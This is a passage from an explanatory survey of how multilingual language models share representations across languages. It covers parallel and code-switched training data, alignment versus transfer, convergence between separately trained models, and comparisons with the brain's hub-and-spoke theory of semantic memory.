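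In the synthetic data, the answer is the same string in both languages, so the language doesn't affect the correct output. In real text, the language determines most of the next word's spelling, and a single character is enough to tell English from Chinese. Language is then both highly informative and easy to extract, yet models still develop shared states for such pairs. The account is therefore more convincing as an explanation of why particular facts stay separate than of why whole languages do.

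In four recent language models, Blum and colleagues found that factual answers agreed more with the English ones in languages that shared more tokens with English, with an average correlation of 0.69. This fits the idea that shared tokens make languages harder to tell apart, but languages that share many tokens with English also tend to be related to it or to have borrowed its spelling of names. K and colleagues' Fake-English shared no tokens with other languages and still transferred well on XNLI, though that task depends little on particular facts.

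### Training with and without translations

Many developers add some parallel text to their training data, which seems an obvious way to bring languages together. Leino and Tiedemann (2026), in *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations*, trained four 1.4-billion-parameter models on 200 billion tokens of English and Finnish, with translated sentence pairs making up 0, 1, 2 or 5 percent of the text.

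All four models developed a shared space in their middle layers. The correlation used to measure it, which ignores linear transformations between the languages, peaked at about 0.7 whether or not a model had seen translations. In every model, signs of alignment appeared in the middle layers after only 5,000 steps, or about 10 billion tokens.

Translations may have helped early in training. The researchers used a steering vector to make the models continue English stories in Finnish. During the first 20,000 steps, steering reduced coherence least in the model with 5 percent parallel text. This advantage had disappeared by the end of training, when the steered continuations scored 0.58 points below ordinary Finnish ones on a four-point scale in the model without translations and 0.57 points below in the model with the most.

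The study also casts doubt on two common measures, one of which is the number of language-specific neurons. After an early drop, this number rose in all four models until the end of training, even though the models had a shared space throughout. Most of these neurons were in the first and last few layers, so a growing number may mean that a model is getting better at reading and writing each language, and doesn't mean that the languages are moving apart in the middle layers.

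The other is cosine similarity. Translations were more similar than random sentence pairs even in an untrained model, perhaps because names and numbers are spelled alike in English and Finnish. So a model can satisfy Inequality 1 before it has learned anything. Studies that rely on this comparison should include an untrained copy of the model to show how much of the difference comes from training.

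Leino and Tiedemann could not rule out that some translations remained in their ordinary web text. In *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*, Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026) addressed this by searching their text for documents that contain two languages, such as hotel listings, dictionaries and theses with two abstracts. These made up about 2 percent of the text. Some contained translations, but 72 percent of them were code-switching documents, which alternate between languages without repeating the same content. They trained 1.35-billion-parameter models on English plus German, Spanish or French, with or without the bilingual documents.

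| Training text | Translation (BLEU) | Questions across languages (XQuAD) |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 22.3 | 30.4 |
| No bilingual documents | 9.8 | 27.5 |
| Only translations put back | 20.2 | 31.7 |
| Only code-switching put back | 12.4 | 29.5 |

Removing bilingual documents from the training data cut the models' translation score by more than half. When asked to translate into German, the models often just repeated the English. Even when they wrote German, they lost details, for example by turning "kids" into "Familie" ("family").

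Hidden states show a similar difference between overall meaning and details. Removing bilingual documents from training reduced the matching of single words across languages much more than the matching of sentences. At layer 12 of 24, the model trained without these documents matched 92.5 percent of sentences to their translations, compared with 93.7 percent for the model trained on all the text. For single words, the figure fell from 68.7 to 55.1 percent at that layer, and by half at layer 6.

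Shao and colleagues conclude that understanding and reasoning across languages hardly need bilingual text, because scores on those tasks stayed about the same without it. However, several of the tests don't require transfer between languages. A model can answer a German common-sense question with what it learned from 60 billion tokens of German. The model's scores on paraphrase recognition were also close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. Two tests that give the text in one language and the question in another provide better evidence. The score fell by a tenth on XQuAD and rose slightly on MLQA.

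Mixed-language text can have a much larger effect when there is little data. In *Feeding BabyLMs Macaroni*, Rooryck, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained small models on 100 million words of English, Dutch and Chinese. In one version of the data, another language model had replaced some words and sentences with translations. Averaged over the upper half of the layers, models trained on this version matched English and Chinese sentences correctly 61.4 percent of the time, compared with 5.5 percent for models trained on the unmixed documents. Inserting random foreign words did not have this effect. The alignment also lasted through a final stage of training on single-language documents. This is better evidence on whether alignment recedes than BLOOM's doubtful checkpoints.

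The contrast with Shao and colleagues comes partly from different definitions of code-switching. A translated word in the middle of an English sentence has to fit its context, so it teaches the model what the word means, much as a parallel text would. Code-switching on the web usually adds something new in the second language. The amount of training text probably matters too. Leino and Tiedemann's models had been trained on about 10 billion tokens when their languages began to align without help, far more than the small models were trained on.

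Benchmark scores barely improved despite the better alignment. With the training stages in the same order, the average was 46.7 with mixed text and 46.4 without. *Introducing Code-Switched Contexts to Cognitively-Inspired Bilingual Model Training* (2026) reports a strong rise in similarity for translations between English and Dutch and a much weaker one for English and Chinese. But random pairs also became more similar, so some of the increase was unrelated to meaning.

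### Alignment that does not bring transfer

von Rad, Stenetorp and Lu (2026), in *Alignment without Transfer*, examined this gap by varying only the tokenizer. They trained 39 models with about a billion parameters, either on one language or on English plus German, French, Arabic or Chinese. Every tokenizer had about 64,000 tokens, but these had to cover 419, 20, five or two languages. A tokenizer for 419 languages has few tokens to spare for each, so the model must assemble many words from small pieces.

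Tokenizers for fewer languages generally improved alignment, mainly in the first half of the network. In the English–German models, the share of sentences that matched their translations reached 90 percent at layer 13 with the 419-language tokenizer and at layer 10 with the two-language one. The models also stored facts more jointly. To measure this, the researchers zeroed the 100 neurons most important for a fact in one language and recorded how much less probable the correct answer became in the other:

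shared part = (damage from the other language's neurons − control) ÷ (damage from the language's own neurons − control)

Each control is the damage from zeroing neurons for a different fact. If zeroing the other language's neurons causes a drop of 5 with a control of 4, and zeroing the language's own neurons causes a drop of 8 with a control of 3, the shared part is (5 − 4) ÷ (8 − 3), or 0.2. With the 419-language tokenizer, the shared part was 0.34 for French and 0.10 for Arabic. With the two-language tokenizers, it was 0.56 for French and 0.33 for Arabic. Chinese showed little systematic change.

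None of this made one language more useful for learning the other. von Rad and colleagues compared each bilingual model's predictions with those of a model trained on the same amount of the target language alone. Adding English improved predictions in French, made little difference in German, and worsened predictions in Arabic and Chinese. The pattern was the same with all four tokenizers, and their average effects differed by less than one percentage point.

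This measure combines the benefits and costs of fitting two languages into the same parameters. A bilingual model may gain from shared knowledge and lose as much because the languages compete for capacity. The researchers also trained each model only once. But their results on factual questions support the same conclusion. For languages with the same script, the consistency of a model's answers across the two languages reached about 0.75 to 0.80 after 2 billion tokens and then barely changed. Across scripts, it rose by only 0.04 to 0.07 during training. Over the same period, factual accuracy improved substantially and sentences became better aligned, especially across scripts.

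Similar hidden states therefore do not guarantee that a model can use a fact it learned in one language when working in another. For example, suppose the first two entries of a hidden state mark the language as English or Arabic, and the last two mark whether the text is about Luke Dunn or someone else. A neuron has learned from English text to promote "Edmonton" when Dunn's birthplace comes up. In the simplest form of training, its weights move toward the states it should respond to, including their language entries, so suppose they end up as (2, 0, 1, 0). The neuron becomes active when the dot product of its weights and the hidden state is above 4.5.

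| Text | Hidden state | Dot product | Neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, Dunn | (2, 0, 1, 0) | 5 | active |
| English, someone else | (2, 0, 0, 1) | 4 | inactive |
| Arabic, Dunn | (0, 2, 1, 0) | 1 | inactive |
| Arabic, someone else | (0, 2, 0, 1) | 0 | inactive |

The English text about Dunn has a cosine similarity of 0.2 with its Arabic translation and 0 with the other Arabic text. Inequality 1 holds, and a search for the translation succeeds every time. But the neuron never responds to Arabic text, so the model can't use the fact in Arabic. A neuron with the weights (0, 0, 1, 0) and a lower threshold would work in both languages, but training on English text alone does little to produce one.

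The example also helps reconcile these results with those of Blum and colleagues, whose measure of similarity predicted transfer almost perfectly. Their measure is a much harder test than matching sentences with their translations, because it compares similarity across languages with similarity within one language, at the position where the model has to produce the fact. If two English sentences about Dunn had identical states, the unification score here would be only 0.2.

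Alignment and transfer often rise together. In BLOOM, language pairs with more overlap also had better transfer, with correlations of 0.53 to 0.72. But deliberately increasing alignment doesn't always improve transfer. *How Transliterations Improve Crosslingual Alignment* (2024) reports large gains in alignment but mixed results on tasks. In one test, for example, transfer improved a lot from Polish to Ukrainian but got slightly worse from Ukrainian to Polish. Veitsman, Liu and Schütze (2026) offer a possible reason in *Why Better Cross-Lingual Alignment Fails for Better Cross-Lingual Transfer*. In the encoders they studied, the weight changes that improve alignment were often nearly orthogonal to those that improve task performance, so progress on one contributed little to the other.

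Factual recall in a large English-dominated model shows the same limits. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested checkpoints of OLMo-7B on 1,197 facts in 12 languages. Whether the model recalled a fact depended mostly on how many training documents mentioned it. At the last checkpoint, the logarithm of this number correlated at 0.93 with the probability of a correct answer. The model also recalled some facts in languages whose own text rarely mentioned them, mostly because those facts were common in English. This transfer happened mainly early in training and was largely limited to questions about named entities, such as people and places.

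Script mattered more than ancestry. Accuracy in Arabic, Japanese and Korean typically stopped improving before step 2,000, while Catalan, French and Spanish kept getting better. Greek levelled off early although it is related to English, while Turkish, which is unrelated to English but uses the Latin alphabet, kept improving. Part of the Latin alphabet's advantage may come from shared spellings rather than shared concepts. A model that has learned from English text that the capital of France is "Paris" can give the same string as its answer in French, but in Greek it has to produce "Παρίσι".

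## Models trained separately: does sharing need joint training?

Leino and Tiedemann's models learned similar representations of English and Finnish without translations, but each model still used the same weights for both languages. Even shared weights might not be necessary, because English and Finnish texts describe the same world. A model trained only on English and another trained only on Finnish could therefore arrive at similar representations.

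*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that neural networks with different designs, training objectives and data types are converging on one statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners know the world only from shadows on a wall. In Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026), Phillip Isola, one of the researchers, says that language and vision models align because they are "both shadows of the same world".

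### Why separate models might converge

Huh and colleagues worked out an idealised case. Suppose a model learns vectors whose dot products reflect how much more often two things occur together than they would by chance:

similarity of *a* and *b* = log (probability of *a* and *b* together ÷ (probability of *a* × probability of *b*)) + constant

If dogs and leashes occur together four times as often as they would by chance, and both photographs and texts record this faithfully, a vision model and a language model will both learn a similarity between them of ln 4, or about 1.39, plus a constant specific to each model. The proof covers only one family of training methods, and it requires each data type to preserve all the information about the world. Real data don't meet this requirement, because a caption omits most of what a picture shows and a photograph can't easily convey a belief in free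 speech.

Huh and colleagues also expect convergence to increase with scale, because fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger models are more likely to find a good one, and training tends to favour simple solutions.

To test this, they used captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each item, they found the closest other pictures in a vision model and the closest other captions in a language model, and measured how far the two lists overlapped:

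score = average over items of (shared neighbours ÷ length of each list)

Better language models generally agreed more with vision models. The scores reached only about 0.16 out of 1, though chance is about 0.01 with 1,024 items and lists of ten. The researchers left open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 was noise or a real difference.

### Matching shapes in different positions

In their work on the semantic hub hypothesis, Wu and colleagues compare inputs inside one model, where Chinese and English hidden states have the same coordinates and can be compared directly. Two separately trained models have no common coordinates. The first entry of a hidden state might relate to animals in one model and to verb tense in the other, so researchers either compare each input's nearest neighbours in the two models or fit a map from one model's hidden states to the other's.

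The simplest such map is an orthogonal rotation, which turns the whole space around its origin without stretching it. (Researchers usually allow mirror images too.) Suppose an English model and a German model represent three words with two numbers each, and the German space is the English one turned by 90 degrees:

new state = (−old second entry, old first entry)

| Meaning | English model | German model | English state after rotation |
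|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (3, 1) | (−1, 3) | (−1, 3) |
| dog | (2, 2) | (−2, 2) | (−2, 2) |
| train | (1, −3) | (3, 1) | (3, 1) |

Before the rotation, the English state for "cat" is identical to the German state for "train". Afterwards, every word matches its translation. The rotation leaves the cosine similarity between "cat" and "dog" at 0.89 in both models, because it preserves all lengths and angles. A rotation can therefore line up two sets of states only if they already have the same shape.

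Even models trained on the same text can differ in this way. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) compared nine copies of the small model Pythia-70m trained from different random starting weights. Their hidden states differed by what looked like a random rotation. A sparse autoencoder trained on one copy reconstructed another copy's states less accurately than always predicting their average would, but once a fitted rotation had aligned the states, it worked nearly as well as on its own model. Models can therefore converge on similar representations without sharing a coordinate system.

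Separately trained models differ from a single model with a semantic hub only in degree, because languages do not line up perfectly inside one model either. Libovický and colleagues improved retrieval by subtracting each language's mean representation, and *Fair Fact-Checking* (2026) fits a shift and a rotation to bring a model's states for other languages closer to its English ones.

### Nine models that each know one language

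In *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, Zhou, Salhan and colleagues tested whether models of different languages converge, using the Goldfish models, each trained on a single language. They compared nine languages in 36 pairs: English, French, German, Spanish, Russian, Arabic, Hindi, Chinese and Japanese. The main models share the same 125-million-parameter design, but each has its own weights, vocabulary and about 1,000 megabytes of training text. In a sample of 5,000 lines per language, the researchers found at most 0.1 percent English in the other languages' texts, or about one megabyte per model.

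They gave each pair of models the same sentences in their two languages and compared the hidden states with centered kernel alignment (CKA), which ignores rotations. As a control, they shuffled one side so that no sentence was paired with its translation. On one set of sentences, the average score in the last layer was 0.78 for translations and 0.17 for shuffled pairs. For individual words, the scores were 0.38 and 0.03.

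Shuffling also breaks any match in length or punctuation, so the gap need not come entirely from meaning. But the scores rose steadily as the training text increased from 5 to 1,000 megabytes, which a match in length alone would not explain. (The models for the two larger amounts were also about three times as big, so part of the rise may come from size.)

Related languages matched better. English and German scored 0.82, while Chinese and Arabic scored 0.64. Across the 36 pairs, the score tended to fall as the difference in syntax grew (rank correlation −0.64). If the convergence came only from the world the texts describe, syntax should have little effect, so some of the convergence probably comes from similarities between the languages themselves.

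The result also holds for models that don't share the Goldfish design. Five models with roughly a billion parameters, built by different groups for English, Chinese, Portuguese, Polish and Italian, averaged 0.71 for translations and 0.18 for shuffled pairs.

The researchers then fitted a rotation between the states of each pair of models, using about 4,000 translated sentences, and tested it on about 1,000 others. The nearest state in the other model belonged to the right translation 88.7 percent of the time with the rotation, up from 0.2 percent without it, which is close to chance. More flexible maps, including a small neural network, found fewer correct translations. The rotation worked best in the middle layers, where English sentences matched their French translations 98.1 percent of the time and their Arabic translations 92.2 percent, even after the researchers added the 4,000 training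 sentences as wrong answers.

The rotated states still differ greatly from the target states. In four pairs examined at layer 8, the remaining error was 79 to 93 percent as large as the target states. Retrieval succeeds anyway because the right sentence only has to be closer than the others.

Zhou and colleagues used activation patching to test whether one model could use another model's states. They took the English model's state for a country such as France, rotated it, and inserted it into another model while that model processed a prompt about the capital of a different country. They counted the patch as a success if it raised the probability of Paris.

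| State inserted | Success rate across five target languages |
|---|---|
| the target model's own state for France | 76–98% |
| English state, rotated | 66–85% |
| random state with similar statistics | about 50% |
| English state, not rotated | below 50% |

This criterion is lenient, because a trial counts as a success even if the probability of "Paris" rises only from 0.1 to 0.2 percent while "Berlin" remains at 60 percent. The researchers also chose a separate starting layer for patching in each language, to show the rotation at its best. But they had fitted the rotation to whole sentences rather than to countries or capitals, so its success on this task is good evidence that it carries over some of the content.

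### Swapping facts between 12 models

In *Plato's Key*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) at Stanford applied a much stricter test to 20 pairings of 12 language models, which came from eight families and had 1.5 to 27 billion parameters. They started with 8,800 facts, such as capitals and authors, and for each pair used only those that both models could recall.

One model, the recipient, receives the prompt "The capital of Germany is". The researchers replace its hidden state at "Germany" with another model's state at "France", after this conversion:

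new state = recipient's mean + scale × rotation of (donor's state − donor's mean)

The scale is a single number that matches the overall spread of the two models' states. The swap succeeds only if the recipient outputs "Paris".

The converted state did so in a median of 41 percent of cases, ranging from 34 to 46 percent across the 20 pairs. Inserting the recipient's own state for France worked 55 percent of the time, so the converted state was about three quarters as effective. Random and shuffled rotations never exceeded 2.2 percent. Cheng and colleagues used facts about separate sets of subjects to fit the rotation, choose the layers and measure the results, so the rotation could not succeed by storing the test answers.

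The experiment tests whether the recipient can use the donor's state as well as whether the two models' states are similar, because the recipient's later layers have to work with the inserted state. The researchers replaced the state for the question's subject, and they argue that the recipient then retrieves the answer from its own weights. In a further test, a converted state recovered 18 percent of the facts that the recipient seemed to store but failed to recall. They take this as a sign that recall can fail because of a poor representation rather than missing knowledge, although this assumes that the donor's state did not already contain the answer.

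Rotating one model's states into another's through a third model retained a median of 99 percent of the direct rotation's accuracy, as we would expect if the models had a common structure. Reducing each model's states to 256 dimensions retained 74 percent of that accuracy.

However, these models probably learned from much of the same web text, so they could have converged on the text rather than on the world it describes. The Goldfish models are better evidence here because they learned from different languages, but their patching test was weaker. Repeating the Stanford test between large monolingual models would combine the stronger test with training on different languages.

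### How much of the convergence is real

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that some similarity measures favour large models. Wider hidden states produce higher CKA scores even when two sets of states are unrelated. Deeper models offer more pairs of layers to compare, so the best pair is more likely to score well by luck. To correct for both, the researchers shuffled the items many times, repeated the whole search each time, and found the threshold that shuffled data rarely exceed:

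corrected score = (observed score − threshold) ÷ (1 − threshold)

The correction changes an observed score of 0.4 with a threshold of 0.25 to 0.2. After this correction, the correlation between a language model's ability and its CKA similarity to vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation between ability and nearest-neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models' representations are becoming more similar in which items are close together, but not in the distances between them.

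This weakens the claim about scale more than the findings on monolingual models. Using the single shuffled score of 0.17 as a rough threshold lowers the Goldfish average from 0.78 to 0.73.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) disputes that only close neighbours converge. The researchers linked all the items in each model into one network with the shortest possible total length, then counted the links that two models shared. This agreement also survived the correction and generally grew with model size, but it weakened when the shared links also had to have similar lengths.

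The choice of inputs can matter even more. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison of pictures and captions with far more items. The overlap between lists of ten neighbours fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections, so collection size alone does not explain the drop.

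In a small collection, the closest match to a picture of a car may be any other car. In a large one, the vision model can match it to a car in the same pose, while the language model matches its caption to one about the same make. Koepke and colleagues conclude that representations of images and text match on broad categories but differ in how they arrange the details. Agreement remained stable when they increased the number of neighbours along with the size of the collection. They also found that, among recent language models, better scores on reasoning tests no longer come with closer alignment to vision models.

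*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) notes that the original paper and these three replies apply different criteria and reach conflicting conclusions about the same models. Their results are compatible if convergence means agreement on broad relations, but not if it means identical representations.

The objection about detail should apply less to languages than to images, since a translation preserves much more of a sentence than a caption does of a picture. But the search in the monolingual study covered only a few thousand sentences, many about different subjects. A search among millions would show whether the rotation also matches sentences correctly when the differences in meaning are small.

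### What joint training adds

Convergence could explain much of the similar structure that languages have inside a multilingual model. Separate models matched 88.7 percent of sentences after a rotation, while the jointly trained models of Shao and colleagues matched about 93 percent without one. The models and tests differ too much for an exact comparison, but the figures suggest that most of the structure needed to match sentences can develop without joint training. Zhou and colleagues attribute the sharing to both joint training and convergence, and consider the contribution of convergence substantial.

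Joint training clearly adds a common position. Without a map between them, the separate models' representations matched almost nowhere, and neither model's layers could have used the other's states. This fits the earlier finding of Wu, Conneau and colleagues that transfer suffers badly when languages have separate layers. Convergence may make it easier for a model to bring its languages together, because similar shapes only need to be rotated to line up. To measure the effect of joint training directly, researchers could train one bilingual and two monolingual models on the same text, fit the best rotation in each case, and compare how similar the representations are afterward.

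Convergence between separately trained models does not explain why one language would anchor the shared space. A rotation that maps English representations onto German ones works just as well in reverse, so neither language is the centre. Inequality 2 also can't be tested between two monolingual models, because they don't share a vocabulary.

Wu and colleagues found that Baichuan-2 leans toward Chinese, which suggests that a model's dominant language depends on the mix of its training data. If English led because English text describes more of the world and so comes closest to the common representation, we would expect Baichuan-2 to lean toward English too, since its training data describes the same world.

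## How well the comparison with the human brain fits

Separately trained models may converge because they learn from the same world, and the human brain learns from that world too. The semantic hub hypothesis takes its name from a theory of the brain called the hub-and-spoke model. In this model, the spokes are the areas that handle sight, sound, touch, movement and speech, and each holds its own part of a concept. The hub is in the anterior temporal lobes, at the front of the temporal lobes on both sides of the brain, and it connects the spokes and represents which things are similar in meaning.

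Lambon Ralph, Jefferies and colleagues (2017) review a decade of evidence for the theory, which some of them helped to develop, in *The neural and computational bases of semantic cognition*. The idea of the spokes is older and less disputed than that of the hub. Rogers, Lambon Ralph and colleagues (2004) recount in *Structure and Deterioration of Semantic Memory* that the neurologist Carl Wernicke described the concept of a rose in 1900 as a memory of how it looks joined to a memory of how it feels, so that either memory can bring back the whole concept. Some theories still hold that direct links between such memories are enough without a hub.

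### Why the brain might need a hub

Lambon Ralph and colleagues argue that direct links cannot capture meaning, because the relationship between what people perceive and what it means is too irregular. Fruit provides a simple example. A yellow banana is ready to eat and a green one is not, but a green lime is ready and a yellow one is usually past its best. Suppose that direct links add up the evidence from colour and shape:

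readiness = *a* × green + *b* × lime + *c*

Here "green" is 1 for green fruit and 0 for yellow fruit, "lime" is 1 for limes and 0 for bananas, and a positive total means "ready". The yellow banana requires *c* > 0 and the green lime requires *a* + *b* + *c* > 0, so *a* + *b* + 2*c* must be positive. The green banana requires *a* + *c* < 0 and the yellow lime requires *b* + *c* < 0, so the same sum must be negative, and no choice of numbers meets both conditions. Adding a unit that responds only to green limes solves the problem.

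This shows that the brain needs a place that connects the senses, but not that it needs only one. Lambon Ralph and colleagues think people need a single hub to generalise across all the senses and all kinds of things.

Rogers and colleagues built a small neural network with a hub. Some of its units represent names, some represent visual features such as having limbs, and others represent statements such as "can fly". All of them have two-way connections to the hub units. Each unit repeatedly updates its activation:

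new activation = *S*(sum over connected units of (weight × activation) − 2)

where *S* is an S-shaped function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. When the researchers present the visual features of a canary, activity spreads to the hub, from there to the name and the statements about canaries, and back again, until the activations stop changing. They trained the network on 48 objects, giving it an object's name, appearance or description and adjusting the weights until it could fill in the rest.

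Nobody specified what the hub units should represent, yet they grouped the objects sensibly. Fruits were mixed in with man-made objects when grouped by visual features, but formed their own group when grouped by description. In the hub, they were a separate group that lay closer to man-made objects than to animals, an arrangement found in neither kind of input.

### Patients, stimulation and brain scans

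The main evidence for the hub comes from semantic dementia, a disease that destroys the anterior temporal lobes on both sides. Patients gradually lose their knowledge of what things are, whether they are tested with words, pictures or sounds, and for nearly every kind of concept except simple numbers. Their performance depends on how familiar and typical an item is and how specific the question is, and hardly at all on which sense the test uses. Other abilities are well preserved. Rogers and colleagues describe patients with normal vision, good spatial memory and fluent, grammatical speech.

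Patients with semantic aphasia have usually had a stroke elsewhere in the brain. If these patients cannot name a picture of a tiger, hearing the sound "t" often helps them, and hearing "l" often makes them say "lion". Neither sound helps patients with semantic dementia. Lambon Ralph and colleagues conclude that people with semantic aphasia still have the knowledge but cannot control how they use it, whereas semantic dementia destroys the knowledge.

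Rogers and colleagues tested whether damage to their network would produce the errors of semantic dementia. They asked 15 patients to name 48 drawings, in 57 sessions spread over several years, and compared the answers with those of the network after removing a growing share of its connections. As the damage increased, both the patients and the network more often failed to give any name. They named a related object, such as a horse for a zebra, more often at first and then less often. They rarely confused an animal with a man-made object at any stage. The damaged network calls a zebra a horse because the few features that set a zebra apart are lost first, and the two-way connections then pull the hub's activity toward the pattern for a horse.

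These results have proved hard to reproduce. Guest and Cooper (2012), in *Semantic Cognition*, rebuilt the network, and it worked normally when undamaged. But after they removed between 10 and 70 percent of the connections, its most common naming error was to confuse animals with man-made objects, which patients almost never do. Their training procedure differed in some details because the original description was incomplete. Damage to the hub in such a network can therefore produce the pattern seen in patients, but does not always do so.

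Brain stimulation provides evidence from healthy people. Pobric, Jefferies and Lambon Ralph (2010), in *Category-Specific versus Category-General Semantic Impairment Induced by Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation*, used magnetic pulses to briefly disrupt small areas of the brain. Disrupting the anterior temporal lobe slowed judgments about all kinds of objects, while disrupting a parietal area that represents how people handle objects impaired performance only for man-made ones. The theory predicts this pattern if the anterior temporal lobe is the hub and the parietal area is a spoke.

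Brain scans that correct for distortion show activity in the anterior temporal lobes for words, pictures and sounds, as the theory predicts. Earlier studies often found little activity there, which long seemed to contradict the theory. Lambon Ralph and colleagues attribute those results to technical problems that make functional MRI, which tracks blood flow, miss much of the region. Recordings from electrodes on the brain's surface also show that the region represents detailed meaning from about 250 milliseconds after a person sees an item.

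### One hub, several hubs or none

*Naming and conceptual understanding in frontotemporal dementia* (2019) lists several alternatives to this interpretation. Some researchers think that concepts arise from the sensory and motor areas without any hub. Others place the hub in the fusiform gyrus, on the underside of the temporal lobe. A third group thinks that language, rather than a general hub, allows people to generalise across concepts. This last view is the closest to the anchoring claim, since it gives words a special role in organising meaning.

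Another alternative is that the brain has several "convergence zones", each for a different task or category. These zones only point to features stored elsewhere and do not represent similarity themselves. Lambon Ralph and colleagues object that separate zones can't easily explain why semantic dementia affects nearly all categories. But some other patients do have trouble with particular categories. People who have had a herpes infection of the brain, for example, often recognise man-made objects better than living things, although the damage overlaps heavily with that of semantic dementia.

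To account for such cases, supporters of the theory now propose a graded hub. Its centre, on the lower outer side of the anterior temporal lobe, serves all the senses equally. The hub responds more strongly to pictures and concrete concepts toward its inner side, and to speech and abstract concepts toward its top. Supporters explain this by proposing that each part of the hub contributes most to the senses it is most strongly connected to. *A structural connectivity convergence zone in the ventral and anterior temporal lobes* (2019) supports this with brain scans showing that the connection patterns of the whole temporal lobe converge at its lower front end.

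A graded hub allows for both general and category-specific damage, so it fits more of the evidence but is also harder to refute. Chen, Lambon Ralph and Rogers (2017), in *A unified model of human semantic knowledge and its disorders*, made the idea more precise by measuring the connections between brain areas and building a neural network with the same layout. They report that the network reproduces both kinds of damage. The hub's exact location is still controversial, according to *White matter network underlying semantic processing* (2024).

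### Comparing the hub with the middle layers

*Like human brains, large language models reason about diverse data* (2025), an MIT news release about the work of Wu and colleagues, likens a model's early layers to the spokes and its inner layers to the hub. Some parts of this comparison fit better than others.

| In the brain theory | In language models | Does the likeness hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Different senses feed one shared representation | Different data types get similar middle-layer states | Yes for languages, partly for images and sound |
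| The hub is a place | The shared space is a stage of processing | Only loosely |
| The hub belongs to no sense | The shared space often leans toward English words | No, for English-dominated models |
| Hub and spokes exchange signals both ways | Signals pass through the layers in one direction | No |
| The current task is represented outside the hub | One hidden state holds meaning and task together | No |
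| Damage to the hub affects meaning in every sense and spares other abilities | Zeroing middle-layer neurons lowers scores in all languages tested | Partly, but the evidence covers only text |

Language models resemble the brain most in how their inputs converge, though this depends on the model. In LLaVA, image states grow more similar to text states with depth, while in Chameleon they stay almost entirely separate. LLaVA's separate image encoder is also something like a visual spoke. The early layers of a text model are less like spokes, because every language passes through the same weights. Arithmetic also fits poorly. Wu and colleagues treat it as one more data type that enters the hub, but people with semantic dementia can lose most of their concepts and keep simple number knowledge. Lambon Ralph and colleagues suggest that a separate pathway through the parietal lobe handles number,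 space and syntax.

A disease can destroy the anterior temporal lobes and leave the rest of the brain working. A transformer has no equivalent place where all its inputs meet, because each token position has its own middle-layer state. But the brain does have something like stages. Broad distinctions, such as between animals and objects, may be available in the anterior temporal lobe after about 120 milliseconds, well before detailed meaning is.

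In Llama, the whole middle-layer state leans toward English, probably because of the mix of training text. The hub in the brain theory has no counterpart to this English anchor. In the network of Rogers and colleagues, for example, no hub unit stands for a word or a visual feature. BLOOM is closer to this than Llama is, because it shares representations without a clear anchor. In the graded version of the brain theory, different parts of the hub do lean toward different senses, and the left side somewhat favours speech and written words. These differences are thought to come from each part's connections.

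The brain theory requires signals to pass in both directions between the hub and the spokes, because a concept emerges from this exchange. A transformer cannot do this while it computes a single token. The output of layer 20 can reach layer 21, at the same position or a later one, but it can return to layer 1 only as a word that the model has already chosen. Nikankin and colleagues created an artificial return path by copying image states from later layers back into earlier ones, and accuracy on images rose. Such a path may therefore be useful to models, even though standard transformers lack one.

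In the brain theory, the hub also does not represent the current task. Spotting a canary requires knowing its colour and catching it requires knowing how it moves, but the concept of a canary is the same for both tasks. In the computer models that Lambon Ralph and colleagues describe, the hub learns such stable concepts because it has no direct connection to the units that represent the task. Dumas and colleagues, however, found the concept and the instruction to answer in Italian in the same hidden state of a language model, although they could change one without changing the other.

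The effects of damage are the hardest part of the comparison to judge. When Zhao and colleagues zeroed neurons in the middle layers, scores fell in English as well as in other languages, much as semantic dementia affects every sense. However, every input to a transformer passes through the middle layers, so damage there could harm all languages even if they shared no concepts, just as cutting a cable that carries many separate calls would interrupt all of them. Semantic dementia is such good evidence because so many other abilities survive.

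A closer test would be to gradually damage the middle layers of a multimodal model and record its mistakes. If the comparison holds, the model should begin to call a zebra a horse, and later just an animal, whether the input is a picture, a recording or a description in Chinese. Its sentences should stay grammatical as this happens. Zhao and colleagues report only scores, which can't reveal this pattern.

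### Predicting brain activity in 21 languages

The hub-and-spoke model is a theory of how the brain combines information from different senses. Spanish and English speech both arrive through hearing, so evidence on whether the brain shares meaning across languages has to come from other research.

Much of this research concerns the language network, a set of brain areas, mainly in the left half, that respond to language. Scimex's *From Arabic to Ukrainian* describes a study in which native speakers of 45 languages listened to *Alice in Wonderland* in their own language. All the languages activated large areas of the left frontal, temporal and parietal cortex. But two languages can activate the same areas even if those areas represent meaning differently for each language.

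de Varda, Malik-Moraleda and colleagues (2025) addressed this in *Multilingual Computational Models Reveal Shared Brain Responses to 21 Languages*. *Nature Neuroscience* published the full study on 23 November 2026, as Veerakone (2026) reports in *Many languages, one common neural code*. The researchers played passages to people in a brain scanner, ran the words through 20 multilingual language models, and fitted weights that relate a model's hidden states to activity in the language network:

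predicted activity = sum over entries of (weight × entry of the hidden state)

In the 2025 version, the first part of the study covered 12 languages. Weights fitted on 11 of them predicted brain activity in the twelfth better than chance, even across language families. Predictions were most accurate from the middle to late layers, and they transferred best across languages in models that gave translations similar representations. In the second part, weights fitted on other data, including recordings of people reading or hearing English, also predicted responses in nine new languages.

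de Varda and colleagues conclude that the shared component is probably meaning. Word length and frequency did not explain the results, and they found no evidence that similar grammar or sounds did.

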